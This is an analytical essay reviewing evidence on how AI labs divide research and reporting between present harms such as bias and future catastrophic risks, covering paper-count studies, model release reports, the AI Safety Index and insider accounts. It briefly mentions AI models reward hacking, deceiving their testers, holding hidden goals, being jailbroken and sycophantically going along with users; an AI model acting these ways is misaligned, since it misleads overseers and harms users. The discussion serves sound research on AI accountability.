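For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, one of its two authors labelled 3,550 abstracts by hand. The study found that both fields used autoencoders, which compress a model's internal activity or break it into simpler parts. Ethics researchers used them to find bias in what a model had learned, so these tools can help with present harms. Safety researchers used them to find concepts that people could understand. The study also found that safety abstracts had become more like ethics abstracts over time. That could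 mean the two fields are converging, but according to the study, AI writing tools may be making scientific prose more uniform.

Suppose an interpretability researcher finds the part of a hiring model that tracks an applicant's gender. Suppressing that part and repeating the paired-CV test would produce evidence about a present harm. If the researcher stops after finding it, the paper offers a tool that others might use to study hiring bias or deception, though perhaps nobody will. Much of the work in the largest category probably could serve both purposes in this way but does not yet do so.

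### How seldom safety papers deal with people

Of the 2,182 safety abstracts, 246 (11.3%) mention harm that AI causes to people or social groups, compared with 77.8% of ethics abstracts. One sentence was enough for an abstract to count. The coding rules excluded catastrophic risk on its own and general references to "harmful content". For example, an abstract warning that a model could help someone kill millions would not count unless it also named a social harm. The 11.3% therefore measures attention to social harms such as discrimination, and does not show that the other safety papers ignore harm to people.

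The difference in evidence is harder to explain away:

| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Analysis of a model's internals | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Evidence from deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Safety researchers overwhelmingly measure models and seldom study the people who use them. Evidence from deployed systems is also rare in ethics papers, with fewer than one in twenty using it. This is likely because most conference authors can't see companies' usage records. Labs don't have that excuse, since they can see their own. Ethics researchers have done more than safety researchers to gather the evidence available to them, by recruiting participants and auditing public products.

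*Whose Safety?* mainly tests whether safety research leaves out harms to Black people. None of the 2,182 safety abstracts names Black or African-diaspora communities, and only eight mention race at all. Race is not a substantial topic in any of the 91 papers that evaluate harm and trustworthiness, even though that category explicitly includes biased outputs. The ethics abstracts do only a little better, with 77 of 4,226 (1.8%) naming these communities. Of the 254 papers in the whole collection that focus on race, 137 refer only to racial or ethnic minorities in general.

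### How definitions change the count

Race is absent from safety papers partly because of how the papers were sorted. Silva and Oduro chose a narrow definition of safety because it resembles the one companies use in their safety frameworks. Under their rules, a paper on social bias in a language model counts as ethics unless it treats the bias mainly as a safety problem of frontier models, for instance as part of a harmlessness benchmark. A paired-CV study would normally count as ethics, even if a lab's safety team wrote it. The rules also divide privacy research, classifying work on training models to protect private data as ethics and work on extracting private data from language models as safety.

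Silva and Oduro acknowledge the problem and offer three measures that they say do not depend on the class labels:

- **Mentions of race:** 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention it.
- **Vocabulary:** 3 of the 254 race-focused papers describe racial harm in safety terms.
- **Place of publication:** 55% of the race-focused papers appeared at the three ethics conferences, and only 30 papers appeared at the four machine-learning conferences.

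I would trust

 these checks to different degrees. Counting mentions of race within the safety class does depend on the labels, because rules that move bias papers out of that class also remove the papers most likely to mention race. The vocabulary check is better, but the model that judged the vocabulary already had the paper's class and the definitions of both fields in front of it. Place of publication is the most convincing, since a conference's decision to accept a paper has nothing to do with how a language model later labels it.

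The labels are fairly reliable for some purposes. When a second language model repeated the first stage on a sample, the two models agreed on whether to keep a paper in an estimated 98% of cases. They agreed less often, in 85% of cases, on whether safety or ethics was a main goal or a side note. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.46 for that question. Kappa tends to be low when most papers get the same answer, as they did here, and a measure less sensitive to this gave 0.79.

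One of the study's authors then reviewed the disagreements, and agreed with the original model in 29 of 34 cases on the side-note question but only 12 of 30 on the first-stage question. In the other 18 first-stage cases, the model had kept papers it should have dropped. The exact totals are therefore uncertain, but errors on this scale could hardly account for a rise from 34 papers to 1,282.

A different definition changes the picture much more than these errors do. Roytburg and Miller classified papers from many of the same conferences, but counted robustness, verification and the explanation of models in general as safety. Silva and Oduro found 4,317 papers that appear in both collections and compared the labels from their own first stage:

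| Label in *Whose Safety?* | Papers that Roytburg and Miller called ethics | Papers that they called safety |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 81.1% | 9.6% |
| Safety | 4.7% | 27.3% |
| Reliability | 4.5% | 31.0% |
| General machine learning | 9.6% | 32.1% |

The two studies define ethics in largely the same way, but nearly three-quarters of the papers that one counts as safety don't count as safety in the other. Someone could use the broad definition to argue that safety research is practical and concerned with today's systems, or the narrow one to argue that it ignores ordinary failures, because the narrow definition puts much of the work on those failures under reliability.

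In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) used a broad definition and reached the first of those conclusions. They searched two databases in November 2023 for AI papers containing words that begin with "safe", "robust" or "align", and followed citations from 11 influential papers. They excluded papers that didn't present a clear need for safe AI or that applied only to one narrow field, which left 383. The most common concern was noise and outliers, as when a classifier fails because some of its training examples have the wrong labels. The least common was undesirable behaviour, the group that includes the few papers on existential risk.

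Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is largely an extension of ordinary safety engineering, like the work that keeps aircraft reliable. Their search for "robust" was bound to return many papers on robustness, so the conclusion partly reflects the search terms. The search also ended just before the fastest growth in safety papers. But catastrophic risk is a small subject under both this broad definition of safety and the narrow one in *Whose Safety?*, so its rarity at conferences is one of the better-supported findings in this literature.

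### Do the two communities work together?

Roytburg and Miller used their collection to study collaboration. They began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, although the 2025 papers from NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest machine-learning conferences, were not yet available. They searched for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model discard irrelevant matches, which left 6,442 papers. They built a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, linking those who had written a paper together.

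They found that 83.1% of ties stayed within one community. Of the shortest chains of co-authors linking safety researchers to ethics researchers, 88% passed through the best-connected 5% of authors. (Their abstract attributes this to 5% of papers, but the results are for authors.) These numbers suggest that the two groups rarely work together, but the study also classifies 51% of the repeat authors as mixed, meaning that their papers contain keywords from both lists.

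How the study labels authors helps reconcile these findings. It counts an author as purely safety only if every keyword in that author's papers comes from the safety list. Any coauthor therefore has a safety paper too and can't be purely ethics. Direct ties between the two pure groups are impossible, so the 17% of ties that cross the divide must involve mixed authors. The calculation seems to have assigned each mixed author to one side. Someone with nine safety papers and one ethics paper would then count as a safety researcher, and the 83.1% of ties within one side would include many between people who have worked on both subjects. Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1% as collaborations between authors "exclusively focused" on one field, which can't be right if half the authors are mixed.

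Some of the separation also comes from the method. Roytburg and Miller label authors using the same papers that link them, so co-authors are automatically alike in at least one respect. They tested their result by shuffling the labels at random, which removes this likeness, so almost any real network would look more divided than the shuffled version.

The 51% figure has the opposite weakness. The safety list includes everyday research words such as "testing" and "validation", and the ethics list includes "transparency". A fairness paper that describes its testing could make all its authors count as mixed, even if none of them has ever worked on safety.

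The reliance on a few well-connected authors is even weaker evidence of a divide, because a few prolific people connect most co-author networks, whatever the subject. With the labels shuffled, 86.4% of the chains still ran through the top 5% of authors, compared with 88.1% in the real network.

The share of researcher pairs connected through a short chain of co-authors is a better measure of separation. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were connected, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled. The figure was 23.6% for pairs of safety researchers but only 15.0% for pairs of ethics researchers, so an ethics researcher was slightly more likely to be connected to a given safety researcher than to another ethics researcher. At seven steps, the difference between pairs within a community and pairs across the two was no longer statistically significant. There does seem to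 be a divide, but it is much smaller than the 83.1% figure suggests.

Roytburg and Miller suggest that the two communities should share some tests. Their example is a benchmark that tests whether a model can resist jailbreaks while treating different groups fairly. A toxicity filter that blocked attacks but also blocked speakers of African American English would pass a typical safety test and fail this one. Researchers could run the benchmark before a model's release, without access to company records.

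## What developers test and report when they release a model

Labs decide whether to write a paper about a test, but they usually publish some kind of report when they release a major model. These reports can include bias tests that the paper counts missed.

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, reviewed 186 reports that developers published with new models between 2018 and autumn 2025, and 248 sources that appeared after release. Companies wrote about five-sixths of the release reports, including 17 from OpenAI, 15 from Google and nine from Anthropic. Of the later sources, 211 came entirely from outsiders, 17 from the developers themselves, and 20 from developers who had tested their own models alongside other people's.

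### How Reuel and colleagues scored the reports

The study covers seven social impacts:

- bias and stereotypes
- sensitive content, such as hate speech and culturally offensive material
- unequal performance, as when a model works less well in some languages
- environmental costs
- privacy
- financial costs
- the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content

For each impact, Reuel and colleagues gave a score from 0 to 3 for the detail of the reporting. In the case of biased hiring advice, the four levels might look like this:

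- **0:** The report has nothing on bias, or only a general remark about it.
- **1:** The developer writes that it checks its models for bias, and adds no details.
- **2:** The developer gives the model's score on a named bias benchmark but hardly explains the test.
- **3:** The developer describes the CVs, the names and the instructions to the model, gives the gap in scores, and explains what the test could miss.

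The scoring rules are more lenient for environmental impact and financial cost. A developer that reports which chips it used and how long training took gets a 1, because readers could use those facts to estimate the impact and cost.

Sixteen volunteers did the scoring. When two of them independently scored the same 390 items, they agreed exactly on 85% and came within one point on 96%, so the scores are fairly reliable. But the scores measure how much a developer disclosed about a test, not how good the test was. A developer could score higher for a bad test that it described fully (3) than for an excellent test that it mentioned in one sentence (1).

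### Most of the gap comes from missing subjects

First-party reports averaged 0.77, and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64. This comparison makes developers look worse at describing their tests than they are, because the study selected the two kinds of source differently. Reuel and colleagues searched for third-party work on each subject, so any bias study they included had tested for bias. They included release reports because a model had come out, and gave a report 0 for every subject it omitted.

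The study's quarterly averages and its counts of missing subjects make it possible to separate silence from poor description:

| Subject | Release reports with nothing on it | Average score, all release reports | Average score where the report covers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content | 50% | 0.91 | 1.8 |
| Unequal performance | 65% | 0.72 | 2.0 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% | 0.70 | 2.1 |
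| Environmental costs | 59% | 0.66 | 1.6 |
| Financial costs | 54% | 0.54 | 1.2 |
| Privacy | 83% | 0.28 | 1.6 |
| Data and moderation labour | 92% | 0.12 | 1.5 |

Release reports scored an average of 0.56 across all seven subjects. The published average of 0.77 seems to include reports that developers issued later, which tended to be fuller. Counting only the subjects that a release report covered, the average was 1.7 overall and 2.1 for bias. Outsiders' bias tests of Anthropic's and Google's models averaged 2.8. Developers who report on bias therefore usually give real results, and the bigger problem is that two-thirds of release reports contain nothing about it.

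Reuel and colleagues also found the gap between developers and outsiders in a regression that controlled for the developer, its country and the year. The regression counts the same zeros, so it doesn't solve the problem. They say the gap holds for all seven impacts, but they found no third-party evaluation of moderation labour, so their data can support that claim for only six.

Among the largest labs, Google averaged 1.30, the highest of any developer in the study, followed by Meta with 1.18. OpenAI averaged 0.74 and Anthropic 0.51, while xAI scored 0 on every subject in all three of its releases. Anthropic's average was low partly because it reported nothing on environmental costs or moderation labour. On bias and sensitive content, its scores were close to OpenAI's.

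Developers sometimes publish the missing results later. OpenAI released fairness results for GPT-3.5 about a year and a half after it released the model, so anyone who chose the model to screen job applicants in the meantime did so without those results.

Outsiders can fill only some of these gaps. They can test a public model for bias, but only the developer knows how much computing power it used or whom it paid to label data. One interviewee said that energy use depends on where a data centre is, and that some providers of computing power won't disclose even the postcode.

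Third-party testing also makes models easier to compare. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes 17 benchmarks from the start-up Gray Swan, on subjects including manipulative design and ideological bias. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a reward hacking rate of 0.8%, compared with 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Readers could not make that comparison from company reports if each company had chosen its own test.

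### The fall in reporting on bias and environmental costs

Combining the quarterly averages, weighted by the number of models, gives these scores for release reports:

| Period | Models | Bias | Environmental costs | Sensitive content | All seven impacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 0.94 | 1.71 | 1.12 | 0.84 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
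| First half of 2025 | 36 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 11 | 1.09 | 0.18 | 1.36 | 0.66 |

Reporting on environmental costs fell the most and did not recover. Reporting on bias fell more slowly, then rose in the third quarter of 2025 to its highest level since early 2023. Reporting on sensitive content and privacy also rose that quarter. But one quarter with only 11 models can't show that the decline has ended. The average score for bias would be the same if four reports scored 3 and seven scored 0.

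The averages could also have fallen because new companies entered the market and reported little. Reuel and colleagues therefore compared successive releases from the same developers. Meta reported on bias in detail for its OPT model and its first two Llama models, but only vaguely for its most recent release in the study. Google's and Anthropic's reporting declined similarly. This comparison is better evidence of a decline than the small counts of papers on bias, but it only covers what companies disclose. They may have continued to run tests without publishing the results.

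Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) notes that almost all leading developers publish results on capability benchmarks, while few publish results on responsible-AI benchmarks. According to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades companies on what they disclose, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of that drop may have occurred because the index's researchers added new indicators and graded some companies for the first time, including xAI, which scored 14.

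### What interviewees said about the choice of tests

To understand these patterns, Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people in September and October 2025. Five worked at companies, two at non-profits, two in academia, and one at a civil society organisation, although the researchers describe all ten as representatives of model developers.

One company employee said evaluations are often run only if they help product adoption, affect business metrics or are something "regulation forces us" to do. Another also mentioned compliance, as well as wanting to know the risks before making a decision. These motives are close to usefulness, regulation and reputation, the three incentives Delaney and colleagues proposed for safety research.

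Reputation helps explain why sensitive content gets the most attention. An academic who works on evaluations said that companies worry about toxic outputs because they already see them as a corporate risk, whereas bias and unequal performance affect reputation less. A screenshot of a chatbot insulting someone can embarrass its developer within hours, while a small gap in hiring scores shows up only when someone compares many CVs. A company employee added that sensitive content is also easier to define and measure.

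Interviewees gave two reasons for the neglect of bias. The employee who had described the business motives said that bias gets reasonable consideration but isn't a priority, and that in the current political climate "it's something we downplay". The academic said that bias depends heavily on context and that there are no evaluations for it. But a third of release reports cover bias, and outsiders have published many detailed tests. The academic's point about context better explains why results from a general benchmark may not be very informative about a particular use, such as hiring.

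Concern for reputation leads companies to publish less about their environmental impact. One employee called the environment a touchy subject and said that companies report nothing because they don't want to look bad. Developers published much more about this impact in 2022, so at least some of them know how to measure it. By contrast, Reuel and colleagues think there are still no reliable methods for measuring privacy and moderation labour.

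Nobody quoted in the paper blames research on catastrophic risk for the lack of bias testing. One interviewee at a non-profit mentioned a shortage of research staff, which would be consistent with the two subjects competing for researchers. But the interview guide had no question about catastrophic risk, and the paper includes only selected quotations, so the absence of such blame is weak evidence against the distraction argument.

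The interviews have other weaknesses. Reuel and colleagues recruited people through their own contacts and then through those people's contacts. They also showed participants charts of the trends before asking what caused them, which may have encouraged people to explain a decline they hadn't noticed. Because the interviews are anonymous, readers can't tell whether anyone from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind took part.

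### Scoring severe risks on the same scale

Reuel and colleagues left out tests for catastrophic risks. They looked at joint evaluations by groups such as METR and the UK's AI Security Institute, but excluded them because the evaluations covered subjects such as biosecurity. The low scores therefore show only that developers report little about several present harms. They do not show that developers report more about future risks, or that work on future risks led them to report less about present harms. A company that said very little about any kind of test would get the same scores. The seven impacts also have no category for emotional dependence, and the data include no models released in 2026.

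To compare both kinds of test directly, a researcher could list every section of one system card that contains test results, assign each section to the main harm it addresses, count its pages, and score its detail from 0 to 3. The card below and its numbers are hypothetical.

| Subject | Pages | What the card reports | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 12 | Tasks, results, comparison with experts, limits | 3 |
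| Cyberattacks | 10 | Success rates, with little about the set-up | 2 |
| Hidden goals | 8 | Experiments, results, limits | 3 |
| Bias | 1 | A score on a named benchmark | 2 |
| User wellbeing | 2 | A statement that staff consulted experts | 1 |
| False statements | 2 | Questions, scoring method, results, limits | 3 |
| Child safety | 1 | A refusal rate on a named test | 2 |

The three severe risks take up 30 pages and the four present harms take up six. The average scores for detail are much closer, at 2.7 for the severe risks and 2.0 for the present harms. The severe risks take more pages partly because a lab needs many tests to decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold, whereas it can report a bias benchmark in a paragraph. Detail is a better guide than length to whether readers can check the result. The section on user wellbeing is the worst in this card, but it is longer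 than the sections on bias and child safety.

Classification matters here as much as it did in the counts of papers. Suppose the card also had four pages on sycophancy. Counting them as a present harm would lower the ratio to three to one, while counting them as a future risk would raise it to nearly six to one. A careful study would report sycophancy separately or give both figures.

Even an accurate count of one card would show only how a lab divided its reporting at one release. A researcher looking for displacement would need several cards from the same lab. If the bias section shrank each time the weapons section grew, displacement would be plausible but not proven.

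### What the AI Safety Index grades

The Future of Life Institute assesses both present harms and severe risks in its AI Safety Index, though it grades companies rather than the detail of their reports. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts reviewed evidence collected up to 3 June on nine companies. They gave each company letter grades in six areas, though not every reviewer graded every area, and the institute averaged the grades. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator.

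Three of the six areas are relevant here:

- **Current Harms** covers results on outside safety benchmarks, safeguards such as watermarks and privacy protection, the company's record of serious incidents, and military use of its models.
- **Existential Safety** covers the company's strategy for controlling very advanced AI, its monitoring of models used internally, its technical safety research, and its support for outside researchers.
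- **Risk Assessment** covers tests for dangerous abilities and the involvement of outside testers.

| Company | Current Harms | Existential Safety | Risk Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | D+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | D+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | D | C+ |
| Meta | D- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | C- | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | C- | F | F |
| xAI | F | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | D- | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

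Seven of the nine companies did better on current harms than on existential safety, and the other two failed both. This doesn't necessarily contradict the criticism that labs put distant risks first, because the two areas measure different things. Current Harms mostly measures how existing models and safeguards perform, while Existential Safety largely assesses whether a company has a credible plan for systems that nobody has built yet. A company could put most of its researchers on existential safety and still get a D because nobody knows how to solve the problem.

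Risk Assessment is closer to what labs test before a release, and the pattern does not hold there. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI did better on it than on current harms. Anthropic, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek did worse, and Mistral failed both. The differences at the three leading labs are small enough that a few different judgements by reviewers could have reversed them.

The reviewers also found gaps in how the leading labs test for severe risks. The labs record how they try to bring out a model's full abilities, such as by testing a version trained to help without the usual refusals. But no company had run a human uplift trial on its flagship model in the index. These trials compare how well people carry out a harmful task with and without the model's help. Almost no company had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI said that outside testing finished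 only after a period of broad internal use.

The Current Harms grade has a narrower basis than its name suggests. One reviewer said it was not fully representative of current harm, and the institute says readers should treat benchmark results as a minimum. The institute lists psychosis linked to AI, self-harm and the loss of users' independent thinking among the harms that benchmarks miss. The indicator for serious incidents can include some of these cases, but only after they become public.

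A good grade also doesn't mean that a company reports its own tests well. Anthropic has the best grade for current harms and Google DeepMind has a C, but in the study by Reuel and colleagues, Anthropic's release reports scored 0.51 for detail and Google's scored 1.30. The two studies cover different periods and measure different things. A model can do well on outsiders' benchmarks even if its developer publishes little about bias.

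The index is also flawed as evidence about research choices because its Existential Safety category includes an indicator for published research and its Current Harms category does not. A lab can therefore improve its grade with a paper on interpretability, but there is no indicator specifically for a study of emotional dependence. The Future of Life Institute, whose mission is to reduce large-scale risks, chose these indicators. David Krueger, one of the index's reviewers, initiated the 2023 statement on extinction.

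However, the panel disagreed about what matters. One reviewer thought that companies defined dangerous capabilities too narrowly and were out of touch with real risks, including deaths. A reviewer also argued that alignment is inadequate as the main safety strategy, because some of the worst harms so far, including suicides, arguably happened when models went along with users too readily. On that view, research meant to make future models obedient could fail to reduce sycophancy or even make it worse.

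Compared with the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), the new edition gives little sign that labs were trading work on present harms for work on future risks, or the reverse. Between December 2025 and July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both improved slightly on current harms and on existential safety, while both fell from B to C+ on risk assessment. The institute added two indicators to Current Harms and one reviewer to the panel between editions, so some of these changes may not reflect anything the companies did.

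## Accounts from inside companies: staffing, computing power and permission to publish

Papers and system cards show only what a lab finished and chose to release. Outsiders depend on people who worked there, and on the reporters who talk to them, to learn why a team lost its computing power or why a finding never appeared. Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people about how developers choose tests, but most inside accounts date from a resignation or the closing of a team. A well-documented account can prove that something can happen, but not how often it does.

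### The promise to OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems more intelligent than all humans combined. No such system existed, so this was research on future risks. OpenAI promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned within days of each other. OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining staff.

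Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited six anonymous sources familiar with the team's work, who all said that the team never got close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders routinely refused its requests for extra chips between quarterly budgets. The team published experiments in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. Leike made a similar complaint under his own name, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

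It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke its promise, because nobody told the team how to calculate the 20%. One of Kahn's sources said it could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% a year for three years with most of the total in the fourth. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker reported in 2026 that the team received about 1–2%, on the oldest hardware. That fits the early years of the last schedule, but OpenAI closed the team after ten months, long before the fourth year.

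OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike publicly and wrote that safety work had to keep up with the stakes of each new model. They described an approach that relied more on testing models under development than on theories about controlling much more powerful ones. Goldman (2024) cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI would fold the team into its broader research, so the work may have continued in some form. But Fortune (2024) named eight more researchers who had left by late August, including the cofounder John Schulman.

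Research on distant risks lost a team and its leaders. The only safety research that may have gained is the testing of upcoming models, which can cover both weapons and everyday failures. Kahn does not report any source saying that the chips went to research on present harms.

Office politics may also have affected the team's access to chips. Sutskever had voted to fire Altman in November 2023 and never came back to work after Altman returned. Five sources said the team's trouble getting chips became worse after that, while another said it had existed from the start. If the five are right, the team suffered partly because it had lost the one person with enough influence to argue for its budget.

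### The end of AGI Readiness

OpenAI broke up a second team in October 2024, when Miles Brundage left. His AGI Readiness team had worked on whether the company and the world were prepared for increasingly capable AI. In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready, and that the world wasn't either.

He said he left because he wanted time for research he thought would be more useful outside industry, wanted to be less biased, and had done much of what he set out to do. He also found it hard to publish on all the topics that mattered to him, because so many people at OpenAI reviewed its work from so many angles. He thought companies could reasonably impose some limits, and he had helped write OpenAI's own rules, but "for me the constraints have become too much". He still recommended OpenAI as a place to work.

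Despite its name, AGI Readiness worked on present harms as well as future risks. Teams under Brundage had started OpenAI's programme of outside red-teaming, led the work on its first system cards and published on the social effects of language models. Until shortly before he left, AGI Readiness also included the company's economic researchers. OpenAI moved them under its new chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, and distributed everyone else among other teams. Some projects went to a new team, Mission Alignment.

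The group studying present effects was therefore the only part of the team to survive as a unit. Brundage did not describe this as a contest between present-day research and research on future risks, although on an organisation chart it looks like a gain for the first at the expense of the second. The economists also soon had complaints of their own.

### Complaints from OpenAI's economists

Tom Cunningham, an economist on the team, left OpenAI in September 2025. In his farewell message, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), which summarised a Wired investigation. Wired's sources said that at least one colleague had also left and that OpenAI had become more cautious about publishing research on harms such as job losses.

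Landymore's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth* added that an economist who had previously worked with OpenAI complained that it was publishing more and more work that glorified its own technology. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* reported that Chatterji answered to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, whose background is in political damage control. All three articles draw on the same Wired investigation, so they do not corroborate one another.

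OpenAI denied suppressing research. A spokesperson, Rob Friedlander, said the company had expanded its economic research since hiring Chatterji and that the team's analysis covered disruption as well as benefits. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, wrote to staff that OpenAI should not avoid hard subjects. But he said it should build solutions as well as publish research, because people expected it, as the leading company putting AI into the world, to take responsibility for the outcomes.

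Both accounts could be true, since a company can hire more economists and give them less freedom. Kwon's principle could also delay the most important findings. If an economist found that chatbots were eliminating entry-level jobs, OpenAI might have no solution to offer and could delay publication indefinitely. In *On closed-door AI safety research*, an online essay about why labs keep results private, a former OpenAI policy researcher complained that it had become much harder to publish work on a problem without also offering a solution.

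In June 2026 OpenAI invited outside economists to apply for projects that use its tools and data (OpenAI, 2026). This could produce research on present effects that outsiders could not otherwise do. OpenAI selects the proposals, partly by how well they fit its priorities, and projects go through a review. When it announced the programme, the company promised independent evidence but did not explain who decides whether unfavourable results are published.

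### Nine people at Anthropic

Members of Anthropic's Societal Impacts team, which studies AI's effects on people, describe much more freedom. In *It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything*, Field (2025) counted nine people on the team, out of more than 2,000 employees. They had studied discrimination, persuasion, elections and work. Field found no direct counterpart at OpenAI, Meta or Anthropic's other big competitors.

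Nine in 2,000 is less than half a percent, but the team's share of research staff is higher because the total includes lawyers, salespeople and other employees who don't do research. In May 2026 Anthropic's research listings included 25 posts by Societal Impacts and 26 by Economics, compared with 51 by Alignment, 38 by the Frontier Red Team and 35 by Interpretability. Post counts are a poor guide to budgets, but these show that the small team publishes regularly.

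Its leader, Deep Ganguli, told Field that executives had supported him throughout his four years there. The best evidence for this is a paper that made Anthropic look bad. The team had built Clio, a tool that groups users' conversations by topic while protecting their privacy. Team members and safeguards staff used it to find a network of bots producing spam that the company's detection systems had missed. They reported the failure in the paper, and Anthropic improved its monitoring.

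That was a fairly easy test of the team's freedom, because Anthropic could fix the problem and take credit for finding it. Publishing evidence that regular users were becoming lonelier would be harder, since the remedy might be for people to use the product less. Public relations staff stayed with Field throughout the visit, and the team needs Anthropic's approval for its work, so the employees Field interviewed had good reasons not to criticize the company.

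The team's complaints were mostly about time and resources. Most members said they had more ideas than they could pursue, and many wanted Anthropic to use their findings more in its products. They also could not see what people did after a conversation ended, which made some of the most important effects hard to study. One member, Alex Tamkin, had moved to the alignment team, but one transfer is weak evidence for the distraction argument.

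Anthropic launched the Anthropic Institute on 11 March 2026, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Launches Institute to Examine AI’s Impact on Jobs, Security, and Society*. Anthropic wrote that it was combining and expanding its Frontier Red Team, Societal Impacts and Economic Research teams under its cofounder Jack Clark. Zoë Hitzig, who had studied AI's social and economic effects at OpenAI, was one of the first hires.

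If all three teams grew as promised, research on future risks and research on present effects both gained staff. Anthropic did not say how many people each team would get. The teams now share a leader, which could make joint projects easier but could also make the teams compete more directly for new posts.

### Google DeepMind's publication rules

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), seven current and former DeepMind scientists described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy to the newspaper. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, adds that some strategically sensitive papers on generative AI faced a six-month embargo.

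Researchers said DeepMind had held back results that showed Google's own models performing worse and others that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. DeepMind responded that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to the wider research community.

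These rules seem to restrict papers based on their commercial sensitivity rather than the kind of harm they study. A comparison of medical errors in Gemini and ChatGPT could be hard to publish, and so could a study of how easily people jailbreak either model. A theoretical paper on supervising future systems would probably be easier. The restrictions have not blocked all safety research. In 2025 Google DeepMind published its long plan for preventing severe harms, and in 2026 it published its experiments on manipulation.

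They do make the paper counts harder to interpret. Strauss and colleagues stopped collecting papers in March 2025, so their count would miss any paper then under embargo. Most of the company papers they counted came from Google.

### Why a lab may withhold a safety result

One reason safety work goes unpublished is lack of time. A result that helps engineers fix a model next week may need months of further work before it is good enough to publish, and busy teams often have no one to spare. *On closed-door AI safety research* suggests that such ordinary causes explain most unpublished safety work, though it says parts of its own argument are speculative. It also describes less innocent motives, mainly concerns about competition, liability and reputation, as well as some cases where publishing would be dangerous.

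The examples below are hypothetical, and each could happen at any lab.

| Reason to withhold | Future-risk finding | Present-harm finding |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | A training method that stops agents cheating would also make a rival's agents more useful | Records of where users get bad advice would show rivals which weaknesses to exploit |
| Liability | A known but expensive safeguard would raise the question of why the lab had not used it | A measured harm could help an injured user sue |
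| Reputation | A model that deceives its testers would alarm the public | A link between heavy use and loneliness would put customers off |
| Danger in the result | Details of a jailbreak or a weapons test could help an attacker | Usually slight, though a study of manipulation could teach someone to manipulate |

The first three reasons apply to both kinds of research, but they are often stronger for present harms because the product is already on sale and the people it has hurt can identify themselves. Evidence about a hypothetical future system can even make a lab look far-sighted.

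The danger of publishing a result is a much bigger concern for research on future risks than for research on present harms. Details can help an attacker, and some researchers worry that models trained on descriptions of misbehaving AI may learn to misbehave, although *On closed-door AI safety research* notes that this may not outweigh the benefits of publishing. When a lab withholds a result, outsiders have trouble telling caution from self-interest, because the lab can call an embarrassing result dangerous and nobody else can check. That excuse would be much less plausible if the result were that a model scores some groups of job applicants lower than others.

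Driverless cars offer a precedent for keeping evidence of present harm secret. *On closed-door AI safety research* discusses a 2025 study by Sandhaus and colleagues, which found that companies were reluctant to share crash data partly because knowledge about safety gave them a competitive edge. Records of harmful chatbot conversations are a reasonable equivalent, since the company with the most of them can improve its product fastest.

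Current and former staff disagree about how much pressure they faced. At OpenAI, Leo Gao said the company published most of its research relevant to existential risk, though he warned that he might be unusually good at ignoring objections. Steven Adler, a former employee, recalled resistance to several projects that drew attention to that risk. Another former employee said the Superalignment team had mostly been free to publish. At Anthropic, one researcher described a policy of publishing safety work even when it hurt the company commercially, but added that not everything was published. These people worked on different projects in different years, so their accounts may all be accurate.

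### Who speaks, and who stays quiet

Former employees who talk to reporters are not a representative sample of a lab's researchers. Those who resigned in anger have a reason to speak, and reporters usually take no interest in researchers who are content or who left for a better salary.

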